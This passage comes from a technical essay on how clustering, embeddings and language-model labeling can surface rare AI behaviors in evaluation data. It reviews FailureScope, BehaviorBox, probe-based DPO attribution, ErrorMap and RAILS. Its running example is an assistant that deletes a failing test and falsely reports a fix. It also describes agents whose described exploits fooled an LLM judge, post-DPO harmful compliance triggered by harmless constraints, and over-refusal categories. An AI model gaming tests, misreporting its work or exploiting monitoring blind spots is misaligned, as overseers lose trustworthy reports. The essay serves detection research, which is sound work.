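Saban chose $\alpha = 0.1$, so the pass-fail record counts 81 times as much as the text. Two tasks on unrelated subjects get almost the same position if the same models fail both. The text matters mainly for separating tasks with nearly the same record.

UMAP then shortens the lists to 30 numbers, and HDBSCAN looks for clusters of at least ten tasks. The pipeline splits any cluster of more than 200 tasks again, and GPT-5.4 names each cluster from the five tasks nearest its center. Saban repeated this with six values of $\alpha$:

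| $\alpha$ | Clusters | Clusters that mix benchmarks | Noise points | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (record only) | 16 | 81.2% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 86.7% | 3.0% | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 78.6% | 23.7% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 66.7% | 26.2% | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 25.0% | 16.4% | 0.08 |
| 1 (text only) | 15 | 40.0% | 45.2% | 0.09 |

When text dominates the clustering, most clusters contain tasks from a single benchmark, probably because the tasks in a benchmark share a subject and a format. When the pass-fail record dominates, science questions can land in the same cluster as arithmetic problems that the same models get wrong, a connection that a text embedding doesn't capture.

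The row for 0.1 is less convincing than Saban suggests. *FailureScope* describes $\alpha$ as chosen by silhouette score, but 0.3 scores much higher, and the advantage of 0.1 is that it leaves few tasks unassigned. The 86.7% can't be right for 25 clusters, because no whole number of them gives that share. It matches 13 out of 15, and *FailureScope* mentions an earlier version with 15 clusters, so the figure may come from there.

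### Missing results and wrong grades

More than half of the entries in the pass-fail records (55.2%) are missing, partly because the twelve leaderboard models have no results on three of the benchmarks. Saban fills each gap with that model's average. This choice affects the categories a great deal. Filling the gaps with zeros gives 10 clusters instead of 25, filling them with 0.5 gives 14, and not filling them at all gives 13. The silhouette scores of these alternatives lie between 0.56 and 0.78, far above the 0.12 of the chosen method, although *FailureScope* credits the averages with better clustering. By comparison, raising HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size from 5 to 30 only moved the number of first-stage clusters between 7 and 10. (How so few clusters become 25 is unclear, since Saban describes splitting only one.)

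The grades may also be wrong. All four recent models failed 453 of the 500 tasks from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. In a cluster about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the tasks, Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, failed 52%, and the larger Llama-3 70B failed 7%. Saban's own graders and the leaderboard probably scored the answers differently, since GPT-5.4 is unlikely to know so much less about business than Llama-2 7B. If so, the cluster reflects a difference in grading.

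*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a study of how twelve models fail at reasoning problems, has the same problem as *FailureScope*. "Compositional Collapse" was the most common failure category for every model, but the paper concludes that this is mostly a product of its own classifier.

Pass-fail data can also expose a bad grader if it comes from two different measures. Saban analyzed 630 recorded runs in which an attacker tried to make an AI agent send data out of an isolated test environment. For one type of attack, a language model that judged the runs reported success in 73–100% of cases, depending on the agent. The environment logged no network commands in these cases, because the agents had described the malicious script without running it. Clustering the results by both measures put these cases in a separate group. An embedding of the agents' text would probably have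 placed them near the successful attacks, since the text was convincing enough to mislead the judge.

### What 1,000 shuffles can show

A silhouette score of 0.12 is low, so Saban ran a permutation test to check whether chance could explain it. Each of 1,000 rounds shuffled every model's results across the tasks, which kept each model's pass rate but removed any tendency of the models to fail on the same tasks. Each round then rebuilt the vectors at $\alpha = 0.1$ and recomputed the silhouette score with the original cluster labels. The shuffled scores averaged −0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.011. None reached the real data's score of 0.140, which came from a repeat run that gave 23 clusters instead of 25.

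The test shows that the models' pass rates alone can't produce this score, but it doesn't show that the tasks fall into distinct kinds of failure. The labels came from the real data, so they will fit the real data better than a shuffled version even if the real data contains no groups. For example, cutting six evenly spaced points (1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6) in the middle gives a silhouette score of 0.51, and only 2 of the 20 ways to assign the same labels score as high. With a hundred evenly spaced points, practically no shuffle would match the cut.

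Statisticians call this double dipping. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) illustrates it by splitting a single Gaussian cloud into two clusters, whose differences can look significant only because the clustering created them. A fairer test would cluster each shuffled dataset again and compare the resulting scores. Saban decided against this because of the extra computation and expected the same conclusion, which may be right. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) derives a test for the difference in means between two clusters that corrects for the clustering step, provided the variance is known.

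Even a fairer test would not rule out task difficulty as the explanation. Shuffling removes every kind of agreement between models, including their tendency to fail the same hard tasks. If tasks differed only in difficulty, with no distinct kinds of failure, the real data would still look very different from the shuffled data.

Better evidence comes from models that the clustering did not use. Saban formed the categories from 17 models and estimated the weakest categories of the 18th from a small number of tasks. He scored the estimates with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. With 50 tasks spread over the clusters, τ was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for randomly chosen tasks and 0.64 for tasks spread over the benchmarks. With 100 tasks, spreading them over the benchmarks worked about as well (0.76 against 0.74). The comparison also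 somewhat favors the clusters, because the ranking being estimated is of those same clusters.

### What a pass-fail record leaves out

A pass-fail record shows that a model failed but not how. An assistant that admits it couldn't repair a function gets the same failing record as one that falsely claims it did. Deleting the failing test even counts as a pass if the grader only runs the remaining tests.

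Pass-fail records don't show why models failed, and this is most visible where every model fails. Saban clustered 363 multi-turn conversations by the results of five models, without any text embedding. Five pass-fail results allow only 32 different records, and the largest of the six clusters consists of 162 conversations that all five models failed. These conversations test different skills, such as resolving ambiguity and keeping to a format, so the models may have failed them for different reasons. The silhouette score was 0.92, but a high score is easy to reach when many points are identical.

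Clusters like these are also hard to name. For the earlier version with 15 clusters, Saban had a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, check ten tasks from each cluster against the cluster's name. Only 54.7% of the tasks fit, with 93.3% fitting in the arithmetic clusters and 30% in the parts of the largest cluster. So a cluster can be useful for predicting failures even when its name describes its tasks poorly.

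### Adding the probabilities of two models

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) combines text and performance data for individual words to find where one language model predicts text better than another. It represents each of about 80 million words of existing text with 770 numbers. The first 768 are an embedding of the word in its context, and the last two are the probabilities that the two models gave to that word.

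Two numbers in a list of 770 would have little influence, so Tjuatja and Neubig scaled them up until they made up 70% of the total magnitude. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these lists. The 50 or fewer words that activate a latent most form a group, so a word can belong to several groups. They kept the groups that showed a clear difference between the models, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet name them, and corrected the names by hand.

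The 7B versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 predict text almost equally well on average, yet *BehaviorBox* found more distinct groups in comparisons between these two families than in any other. In another comparison, the chat version of Llama 2 was better than the base version at predicting "were" after "if you". A text embedding might well place these phrases close together, but it doesn't show that the two models differ on them.

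The 70% weight plays the same role as $\alpha$ in *FailureScope*. In trials on a smaller collection, 4.5% of the latents never activated at 70%, compared with 14.7% at 50% and 60.5% at 90%. At high weights, the words in a group often had nothing in common except a large difference in probability. Runs with different random seeds found partly different groups.

The method measures how well models predict existing text, so Tjuatja and Neubig checked whether the differences also appear in text the models generate. They picked eight strings, such as commas and "https", that one of the 13B models had predicted better than the other, and counted them in 500 generated texts from each model. For six of the eight, the model that had predicted the string better also used it significantly more often.

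This method cannot detect a behavior that spans a whole answer, such as a false claim of success, because the individual words are ordinary. The number of groups is also a poor measure of how many differences there are between models. For example, in the comparison of two OLMo 2 models, four of the groups concern references to illustrations in HTML files, and all four have the same median difference.

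### Activations before and after a training step

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, looked for behaviors that a model had picked up in training. They studied OLMo 2, whose developer, the nonprofit institute Ai2, publishes the model's training data and intermediate versions. Ai2 trained the model on example answers and then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it on 378,341 preference pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

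For a given prompt $p$, let $r_0$ be the response of the model before DPO and $r_1$ the response afterwards. Xiao and Aranguri feed both responses to the earlier model and average its activations over the words of each response, which gives $\bar a(p, r)$. The behavior-change vector is the difference:

$$v_{\text{behavior}} = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0).$$

Every training pair $d$, with prompt $p_d$, preferred response $r_d^+$ and rejected response $r_d^-$, gets a vector in the same way:

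$$v_d = \bar a(p_d, r_d^+) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^-).$$

Both responses in a subtraction answer the same prompt, so much of the subject matter should cancel out. This should help with behaviors that appear across many topics.

Suppose that activations consist of two numbers, one for compliance and one for length. A short refusal is (0, 1) and a longer, compliant answer is (2, 2), so the behavior change is (2, 1). A training pair whose preferred response is more compliant but equally long might give a difference of (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the behavior change. If the preferred response is only longer, the difference might be (0, 2), with a similarity of 0.45. If the preferred response is a refusal, the difference might be (−3, 0), with a similarity of −0.89.

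Xiao and Aranguri computed these cosines for a random sample of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and a random sample of training pairs. In the resulting matrix, each row is a prompt and each column a training pair. They clustered the rows and the columns with Ward's method, which puts two prompts together if their changes line up with the same training pairs. For legibility, they left out rows and columns without any cosine above 0.4. They marked four groups:

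- Formatting: after DPO, the model puts section titles in bold.
- Verbosity: it gives longer replies to short greetings such as "Hi".
- Contaminated data: it complies with harmful requests that it used to refuse. The matching training pairs prefer a compliant response to a refusal.
- Refusals: these training pairs correctly prefer refusing, and they have negative cosines with the same harmful requests.

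Because the refusal group shares its prompts with the contaminated data, the matrix shows three changes in behavior. The most interesting finding was a narrower pattern within the contaminated group. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as "no more than 50 words", but still refused without it. Only some of the group's examples showed this pattern, so people had to read through the examples to notice it.

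### How the groups held up

Xiao and Aranguri tested the formatting and verbosity groups by counting. In replies to 16 greetings, average length rose from about 20 tokens before DPO to 34 afterwards. On 500 random prompts, the number of bold markers per response rose from 1.1 to 6.1. They also drew eight new samples of 500 prompts and 500 training pairs and found the same groups by hand. That is reassuring, but they knew which groups to look for and didn't measure the agreement with a metric such as the ARI.

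For the harmful compliance, they retrained the model. They ranked all training pairs by their cosine with an average behavior-change vector, built from 150 prompts that trigger the behavior. On 120 test prompts, the original model gave harmful responses 7.6% of the time:

| Change to 30,000 training pairs | Top-ranked pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses | 1.7% | 5.0% |

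This is strong evidence that the top-ranked pairs contribute to the behavior. Swapping random pairs also helped, so only part of the improvement is due to the ranking. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, ranking them by a language model's toxicity ratings worked better than the researchers' own ranking (3.5% against 5.1%). Retraining tests the averaged vector and gives little evidence about where Ward's method drew the borders between groups.

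They did not retrain for the other two changes, and there is some reason to doubt that retraining would have worked. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee removed the training examples associated with various behaviors from the earlier step of training on example answers. This had little effect on most of the behaviors, including bold formatting.

In OLMo 3, a newer model, the approach also found a group of harmful roleplay requests for which the rate of harmful responses rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% afterwards. Later work from Goodfire, where Aranguri works, gave a better example of a behavior nobody would have tested for. *Predictive data debugging* examined about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo models. According to Ai2, one cluster consisted of fan-fiction prompts about characters who relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.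 Preference training had made the model more likely to write such stories.

Subtraction hides whatever the two versions have in common. If OLMo 2 falsely claimed success equally often before and after DPO, the behavior-change vectors would not clearly show it. Rare changes are also easy to miss in a sample of only 350 prompts. Few outsiders can use the method, because most developers publish neither their training data nor their intermediate versions.

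### Signatures of math solutions

Researchers can also use activations to group single answers, without comparing two versions. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, asked whether solutions to math problems group by subject or by method. They gave 3,800 problems from five sources to eight open models. After each model wrote a solution, they ran the same text through the model again to record its activations.

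For each solution, the researchers computed three numbers per network component. Two measure the average strength of the activations. The third multiplies that strength by the relative size of the gradient, which indicates how much the component's weights would change if the model trained on this solution. Together, these numbers form the solution's signature. They reduced each signature to 20 numbers and clustered the signatures with k-means, separately for each model and source. This gave 40 groupings with 225 clusters in total.

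They compared the clusters with the topics that the sources assign to problems, such as algebra or geometry. A cluster counted as topic-pure if more than 70% of its problems had the same topic. For comparison, they also clustered the text of the same solutions, representing it by word counts that give rare words more weight:

| Basis for clusters | Topic-pure clusters | ARI with the topics |
|---|---|---|
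| Text of the solution | 81.8% | 0.38 |
| Signature | 36.9% | 0.10 |

The 36.9% share is, if anything, too high, because one source has only one topic, so all its clusters are automatically pure. Without that source, the share is 22%. One cluster grouped problems from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory whose solutions all turned the conditions into equations and eliminated variables.

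Low agreement with topics doesn't prove that the clusters follow the method of solution, so Goudarzi and colleagues ran three tests.

The structural test compared the silhouette score of each grouping with those of 200 random groupings with the same cluster sizes. The real grouping scored higher in all 40 cases. The test has the same weakness as the permutation test in *FailureScope*, since k-means groupings would also score higher than random ones on data without groups.

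To test whether the clusters were meaningful, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each read the five solutions nearest the center of every cluster. A cluster passed if at least four of the five followed the same specific method, not just the same topic. Claude passed 82% of the clusters and GPT-5.4 passed 77%. When the five solutions were drawn at random from other clusters, the rates were 6% and 11%. The gap is large, but solutions near a center are likely to be the most uniform in a cluster. The judges also didn't see the clusters made from text, and those clusters might have contained recognizable methods too. The researchers didn't try a modern embedding model, which could do better than word counts.

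The intervention test is the most informative because it changes the method while keeping the problem the same. The researchers took 50 problems and wrote two paraphrases of each, along with prompts that asked for different methods. Solutions by different methods fell into at least two clusters for 60–96% of the problems, depending on the model. In seven of the eight models, 70–84% of the paraphrases stayed in the same cluster as the original wording, compared with only 48% in Mistral-7B.

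These percentages exaggerate the effect because one counts problems and the other counts paraphrases. For Qwen2.5-14B, 78% of paraphrases stayed in the same cluster. If a problem's two paraphrases moved independently, at least one would leave the cluster for about 39% of problems, whereas changing the method led to different clusters for 60% of problems. The method therefore affects clustering more than the wording does, but the wording also has an effect.

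Signatures may also hide rare methods. Goudarzi and colleagues used the silhouette score to choose a number of clusters from 5 to 12, and on competition problems from the MATH benchmark the result was 5 for every model, the lowest number allowed. With 1,200 solutions, each cluster holds 240 on average, and a method that appears in ten solutions would very likely be grouped with others. The signatures also record how strongly components are active but not in which direction, so methods that use the same components to the same degree may be hard to tell apart.

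It's also uncertain whether groups found in activations match groups found in behavior. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained versions of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to show 24 traits, and recorded how each training run shifted the activations on neutral prompts. About half of each shift was in a direction shared by all of them, a general effect of the training. Tests of the models' behavior had grouped the traits along six dimensions, but only one of these, empathy, reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

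## Merging clusters with a language model

In the worked example with a weak embedding, k-means needed 69 common clusters before the 50 false repairs got their own cluster, and most of the 69 have to be merged. A language model can do this by reading samples from two clusters and deciding whether they show the same kind of behavior. The false repairs become a category only if k-means separates them and the language model doesn't merge them into another cluster.

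### Starting with too many clusters

Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, use this strategy to sort conversations with AI assistants by the user's goal. They assume each conversation has only one goal.

1. A language model summarizes the user's goal in each conversation. For specialized assistants, the prompt includes a short paragraph about what the assistant does.
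2. An OpenAI embedding model turns each summary into 1,536 numbers, and k-means sorts them into $k_1$ clusters, where $k_1$ is a deliberate overestimate.
3. A language model describes each cluster in one sentence, after reading ten random summaries from inside the cluster and ten from outside it.
4. The program embeds the descriptions and picks the two clusters whose descriptions have the highest cosine similarity.
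5. A language model reads ten summaries from each of the two and ten from other clusters, and decides whether to merge. If it agrees, it writes a description for the merged cluster. If it refuses, the program doesn't ask about that pair again.
6. The program repeats steps 4 and 5 until the model has refused as many merges in a row as there are clusters left.

The builder only has to choose a starting number of clusters, $k_1$, that is surely too high, not the right number. But as Soroka and colleagues point out, $k_1$ still limits how many clusters there can be at the end, and merging can't recover a goal that k-means failed to separate in step 2. The stopping rule can also leave most pairs unexamined, because 40 clusters form 780 pairs and the program can stop after 40 rejected merges.

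Soroka and colleagues tried this on five collections, and also clustered a random half of each:

| Collection | Conversations | Clusters, half the data | Clusters, all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chats (from LMSYS-Chat-1M) | 1,000 | 21 | 41 |
| Programming questions | 1,000 | 20 | 43 |
| Insurance underwriting | 380 | 6 | 11 |
| Online shopping | 351 | 4 | 8 |
| Databases, terminals and knowledge bases | 1,043 | 18 | 42 |

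Doubling the data roughly doubled the number of clusters every time, and the average cluster stayed about the same size, between 23 and 44 conversations. If the procedure were finding a fixed set of goals, the second half of the data should have added only a few clusters. Perhaps $k_1$ grew with the collection, or the model kept small clusters separate for some reason. Either way, we can't infer how many kinds of goal there are from the final number of categories.

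Two runs on the same data gave similar clusters for three of the collections, but not for insurance or programming. Insurance conversations can be grouped by task or by type of business, and programming conversations by kind of question or by programming language. Soroka and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 label 250 conversations from each collection without clustering, reusing earlier labels or inventing new ones. The labels depended on the order of the conversations. On the shopping data, GPT-4.1 put everything under "Online Shopping and Purchase", probably because its first label fit all the later conversations. Starting from k-means avoids this because the model has to describe the k-means clusters separately before it can merge them.

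### A merge that removes a label

None of the five collections contained a planted rare group, so these results don't show what merging does to one. The worked example can show this. Suppose the summaries describe what the assistant did, and $k_1$ is 70. k-means finds 69 common clusters of about 145 outputs each, and the 50 false repairs form the last one, if we ignore the honest repairs that would stray into it. Suppose also that honest repairs fill 14 of the common clusters.

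| Clusters | Outputs | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 14 clusters of honest repairs | about 2,000 in total | "Repairs a bug in code and confirms the fix" |
| 1 cluster of false repairs | 50 | "Removes a failing test and reports the bug as fixed" |

Ideally, the model merges the 14 clusters and keeps the false repairs separate. The 14 clusters have nearly identical descriptions, so the program submits pairs of them to the model first, and the model merges them one after another. The program then pairs the merged cluster with the false repairs, because both descriptions are about fixing bugs.

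The model now reads ten honest repairs, ten false ones and ten outputs from other clusters. Most of the other outputs are letters, travel plans and recipes, so the two groups of repairs look alike by comparison. If the model merges the two groups, it must write one description that fits both and none of the other outputs. "Repairs bugs in code and reports the result" fits all 2,050 outputs in the merged cluster, but it no longer mentions the removed tests, even though half of the repairs the model read were false.

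Later steps are unlikely to restore the label. The next time the program samples ten outputs from the merged cluster, there is a 78% chance that none is a false repair. The program also deletes the old description, whereas Clio's hierarchy keeps the base cluster's name at its lowest level.

The order of the questions also matters. If the program pairs the false repairs with the honest clusters before those have merged, it may ask about them up to 14 times. Each refusal prevents a merge with only one cluster, and a single agreement is final. If the model wrongly agrees 5% of the time, the probability that the false repairs stay separate falls from 95% after one question to 49% after 14.

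It is hard to say how often a real model would agree. The example merge that Soroka and colleagues print doesn't help, because one of its two groups contains only the line "This group is empty - merge it."

Builders could reduce the risk by taking the outside examples from nearby clusters, as Clio does when it names its clusters. A removed test stands out more next to other programming work than next to recipes. Builders could also add a rule to the merge prompt, such as keeping two groups apart if the assistant was honest in one and not in the other, but that requires knowing what to look for.

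One advantage of merging by description over merging by distance between centers is that it can join clusters on different topics. If a high $k_1$ has separated false claims about hotels from those about tax forms, a language model given a sample from each cluster might detect that they show the same behavior. However, the program may stop before it sends that pair to the model, because the descriptions share few words and the pair is therefore far down the list.

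### Splitting from the top

Nested k-means works in the other direction, first dividing the whole collection into a few clusters and then dividing each of those again. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used it in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, a study of how chatbots might worsen mental health crises. They collected 18 reported cases in six areas: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 generated 120 scenarios from each case, 2,160 in total, with users of different ages, genders and incomes.

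The researchers embedded the scenarios and ran k-means with every $k$ from 2 to 15. The silhouette score was highest at $k = 2$ (0.273), so they kept those two clusters. They then repeated the process within each cluster, with $k$ from 2 to 10, and ended up with 12 clusters. Judging by the numbering, one of the first two clusters split into nine or ten parts and the other into two or three.

With 12 clusters, at most 11 of the 18 cases can have a cluster to themselves, although each case had 120 variations. The researchers hoped to find patterns that their six areas didn't capture, but the five clusters where the chatbots did worst centered on homicide (two clusters), psychosis (two) and addiction (one), all of which were among those six areas.

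The silhouette score tends to be higher for a small $k$ when a small group lies close to a large one. Suppose a collection has 1,000 honest code repairs, 50 false ones and 1,000 letters. Two outputs of the same kind are 1 apart on average, an honest and a false repair are 1.5 apart, and code and letters are 4 apart. With two clusters, code and letters, the silhouette score is 0.74. Giving the false repairs their own cluster lowers it to 0.54, because the 1,000 honest repairs are now close to another cluster and their scores fall from 0.74 to 0.33. A builder who chooses $k$ by the silhouette score will therefore leave the false repairs in the code cluster.

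The false repairs could still form their own cluster at the next level, where the letters are gone. The method has to split the code cluster into at least two parts, and one part might be the false repairs. But k-means still produces the candidate splits, and the silhouette score only selects among them, so the false repairs have to meet the separation condition inside the code cluster.

Nested k-means never rejoins clusters, so a behavior divided by an early split cannot become a single category later. If the assistant falsely claims both to have repaired code and to have sent letters, the first split puts the repair claims with the code and the letter claims with the letters. Splitting from the top tends to lose behaviors that cut across the main topics, as well as small groups that lie next to large ones. Merging from the bottom tends to lose small groups whose descriptions sound like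 that of a larger group.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also applied nested k-means to the 51,693 chatbot replies that another model, GPT-5-mini, had judged harmful. This produced four categories containing 15 patterns of failure, with an average of about 3,450 replies per pattern. Assuming the same spread as in the worked example, a new kind of harmful reply within a pattern of that size would need about 90 instances to get its own center with the strong embedding and about 1,180 with the weak one. Fifteen patterns are few enough to read, but they could easily hide rarer kinds of harmful reply.

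### Letting a prompt set the categories

Some pipelines skip clustering and have a language model write the categories itself. The wording of the prompt then has the role that $k$ has in k-means. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, built such a pipeline, ErrorMap, to sort the wrong answers that models give on benchmarks:

1. For every wrong answer, a language model reads the question, the reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It finds the first major error and gives it a short title.
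2. The model reads the titles, with the number of times each occurs, in batches of up to 500. It writes categories for the first batch, revises them with each new batch and reviews the list at the end.
3. The model assigns every title to exactly one category.
4. The pipeline can repeat steps 2 and 3 inside each category, down to three levels.

ErrorAtlas is the list of categories this method produced from about 7,000 wrong answers, a 10% sample of the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets. The method used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. ErrorAtlas has 17 top-level categories. The most common, "Missing Required Element", covers 15.6% of the errors, and the rarest, "Error Detection Failure", covers 0.7%, or about 50 errors.

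Several instructions in step 2 affect rare errors:

- The list may have at most 25 categories. With 7,000 errors, that is an average of at least 280 per category, and the model can see from the counts which titles are common. The cap didn't force any category out of ErrorAtlas directly, since the model stopped at 17.
- Vague categories such as "Other", "General" and "Miscellaneous" are not allowed. An unusual error therefore needs a specific category of its own, or the model has to stretch an existing one.
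- The model may ignore "low quality or ambiguous data points". An error that occurs only once or twice is hard to tell from a badly written title, so it is an obvious candidate. Ignoring it doesn't remove it from the data. In step 3 it still gets a category, but one that the model wrote without taking it into account.
- Names have to describe general skills. The prompt's example is that "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge" should become "Factual Error".
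- When the model revises the list, it has to check for categories that don't appear in the data. It sees only the current batch, so a category based on a few titles from an earlier batch may look unnecessary.

The ban on "Other" can make a list of categories look more complete than it is. When the developers of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand, they put 10% under "Other". ErrorMap found five categories for the same benchmark, none of them "Other". Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describe the two results as similar, but ErrorMap must have put some errors that people could not classify into named categories.

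However, the prompt for step 3 allows "Other" for titles that fit nowhere. According to the paper's table, 0.8% of the errors ended up there, but according to its text, only one error did. The errors in "Other" are the best place to start looking for unknown behaviors. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also left rare or uninformative categories out of ErrorAtlas, and these contained 295 errors.

The false repairs would probably disappear before any of these instructions applied. Step 1 records only the first major error, which in a false repair is the failed repair itself. The false report comes afterwards, so it never gets a title. If the grader accepts a repair with a deleted test, ErrorMap never processes it.

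ErrorAtlas contains an example of a label that disappears at a higher level. One of its top categories is "Inappropriate Refusal", defined as an unjustified or overly restrictive refusal. One of that category's subcategories is "Failure to Refuse Disallowed", the opposite problem. A developer who reads only the 17 top category names would think these models sometimes refuse too much and would not learn that some of them complied with requests they should have refused.

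Ashury-Tahan and colleagues rebuilt the top level twice to see how much it depends on their choices. With a 15% sample and a rephrased prompt, they found matches for 15 of the 17 categories. The two without a match were "False Positive Detection" and "Error Detection Failure", the rarest named categories. With a 5% sample and a smaller model, only nine had a match. Rarity is a weaker explanation for these misses, because they also included "Factual Error" and "Irrelevant/Extraneous Content", which cover 6% and 7% of the errors.

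The researchers compared the lists by hand and matched some categories loosely. For example, they counted "Naming/Symbol Error" as the same category as "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error". The titles from step 1 also varied when the researchers rephrased that prompt. They read 100 pairs of titles, and the two titles in a quarter of the pairs described different errors.

### When embeddings only suggest candidates

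A language model can also sort texts in batches, with embeddings to help it find earlier labels. *RAILS* (Oliya, Sawczuk and Białobrzeski, 2026) describes how Zendesk, a customer-support software company, uses this method to group support tickets by topic. The program keeps a growing pool of labels, which can start out empty. For each ticket, it retrieves the five labels whose embeddings are closest to the ticket's. The language model reads 15 tickets at a time together with the retrieved labels, and gives each ticket an existing label, a new one, or "noise" if the ticket has no real content. If a new label has a cosine similarity above 0.85 with one in the pool, the program replaces it with the older label.

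Oliya and colleagues tested the method on six public collections of 2,974 to 4,480 labeled texts, such as paper titles and requests to a voice assistant, with 18 to 102 categories each. They ran every combination of four language models and three embedding models. The table gives the ARI, averaged over the six collections:

| Language model | MPNet | Instructor | Zendesk's own embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
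| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.547 | 0.537 | 0.545 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.482 | 0.469 | 0.479 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.482 | 0.460 | 0.466 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.415 | 0.406 | 0.402 |

With each embedding model, the strongest language model scored 0.13–0.14 above the weakest, although Haiku and Gemma were close together. Switching embedding models changed the average by at most 0.022, but the effect was larger on some collections. On one about relations between people, places and things, Sonnet's ARI was 0.46 with MPNet and 0.41 with Instructor.

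This seems to contradict Eklund and colleagues, who found that the embedding mattered most, and Petukhova and colleagues, whose k-means results fell from 0.52 to 0.15 with a different embedding. But the embedding has a different role in those pipelines. In k-means, it alone determines which cluster a text belongs to, whereas in *RAILS* it only determines which five labels the language model sees. A false repair may well retrieve the same labels as a real one, but the model reads the output and can write a new label. If the embedding misses a suitable label, the model may invent a synonym, and the program can still merge the two labels.

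The three embedding models were also more alike than those in the earlier studies. All three were made to compare the meaning of short texts, whereas the earlier studies included the much weaker Falcon-7b and Doc2Vec. A much worse embedding model would probably worsen the results of *RAILS* too, because the right labels would rarely reach the language model and the pool would fill with duplicates.

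The scores also depend on the prompts. Oliya and colleagues wrote a different prompt for each collection and included examples of suitable categories, such as "email", "social" and "qa". K-means had the true number of clusters but no such hints, and it reached an average ARI of only 0.22. The comparison shows that a language model can apply a kind of category somebody has described, but it is weaker evidence that the model would find one nobody had in mind.

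For rare behaviors, *RAILS* has some advantages over k-means. A single ticket can create a label, and the program never removes a label from the pool. But the language model is instructed to prefer existing labels. If "Fixes bugs in code" is already in the pool when the first false repair arrives, that label fits well enough for the model to reuse it, and the program never splits a label later. On Zendesk's own data, the model reused a retrieved label for about 90% of tickets.

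Zendesk's earlier pipeline, UMAP followed by HDBSCAN, left 34–40% of tickets unassigned for three of four customers, whereas *RAILS* labeled at least 93% of tickets for each of the four. The higher coverage is better for a list of support topics, but odd tickets that HDBSCAN would have set aside now get ordinary labels.

The embedding still determines category boundaries in one place, the 0.85 threshold for new labels. The program replaces any new label that scores above this threshold with an existing one, without consulting the language model. It replaced about 78% of the new labels in Zendesk's data, and most of these were probably synonyms. But the labels are only a few words long, and "Reports a bug as fixed" and "Fixes a reported bug" share most of their words. If an embedding model puts them above the threshold, the program moves the false claims of a fix to the older label, although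 the language model had told them apart. Oliya and colleagues used the same threshold with all three embedding models, and their comparison would not show how often this happens because a few misplaced texts barely change the ARI.

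## Screening for rare behavior before clustering

A rare behavior shows up with fewer clusters when it makes up a larger share of the collection. A builder can raise that share by first having a language model read every transcript and answer a broad question, such as "Did the assistant misreport what it had done?" The builder then embeds and clusters only the transcripts that get a "yes." Anthropic used this order for its Clio runs on US elections and computer use.

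### How much a screen helps

Suppose an assistant falsely claims success in 1 of every 2,000 transcripts, and the collection has a million transcripts, so there are 500 cases. A screen that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts passes on 400 real cases and 9,995 false alarms. The share of false claims rises from 0.05% to

$$\frac{400}{400 + 9{,}995} \approx 3.8\%.$$

That still leaves 25 false alarms for every real case, which would be tedious to read through, but k-means can handle that ratio. By the separation condition from the worked example, at $d^2 = 0.5$ the false claims would need 53 common clusters to get their own center in the full collection, but only one after the screen. With the weak embedding ($d^2 = 0.05$), the number of common clusters needed falls from 683 to 9.

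In general, if a behavior occurs with frequency $p$, and the screen catches a fraction $r$ of the cases and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of everything else, the share after screening is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Lowering $f$ raises the share more than raising $r$ does. A screen that caught every case would raise the share only to 4.8%, while one that wrongly flagged 0.1% instead of 1% would raise it to 29%. However, clustering can still separate false alarms from real cases, while the 100 cases that the screen missed never reach it.

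The real gain is probably smaller than calculated above. The false alarms will mostly be transcripts that resemble the behavior, such as an honest report of a half-finished repair, so $d$ may be smaller among the flagged transcripts than in the full collection. The fifth of cases that the screen misses will probably be the subtle ones, so the resulting category may describe only the blatant form of the behavior.

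### Failures that users didn't complain about

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, labeled a large collection in this way to measure how often an assistant fails without any sign of trouble from the user, though they grouped the flagged transcripts without embeddings. They drew 261,792 English conversations from WildChat and dropped those that the dataset's own labels mark as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. A version of Claude then labeled the remaining 196,704. (The paper names Claude Sonnet 4.5 but gives the identifier of the older Claude Sonnet 4.) They also set aside 28,141 conversations in which the assistant refused immediately, which left 168,563. A study of strange refusals would have to start with the conversations they set aside.

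Claude graded each conversation "good" if the assistant accomplished the task without significant issues, "acceptable" if it did so with manageable problems, "poor" if the task failed or the result was significantly flawed, and "critical" if the assistant failed with a confident, wrong answer that could mislead the user. About 37% of the conversations fell below "good", and 16% were poor or critical.

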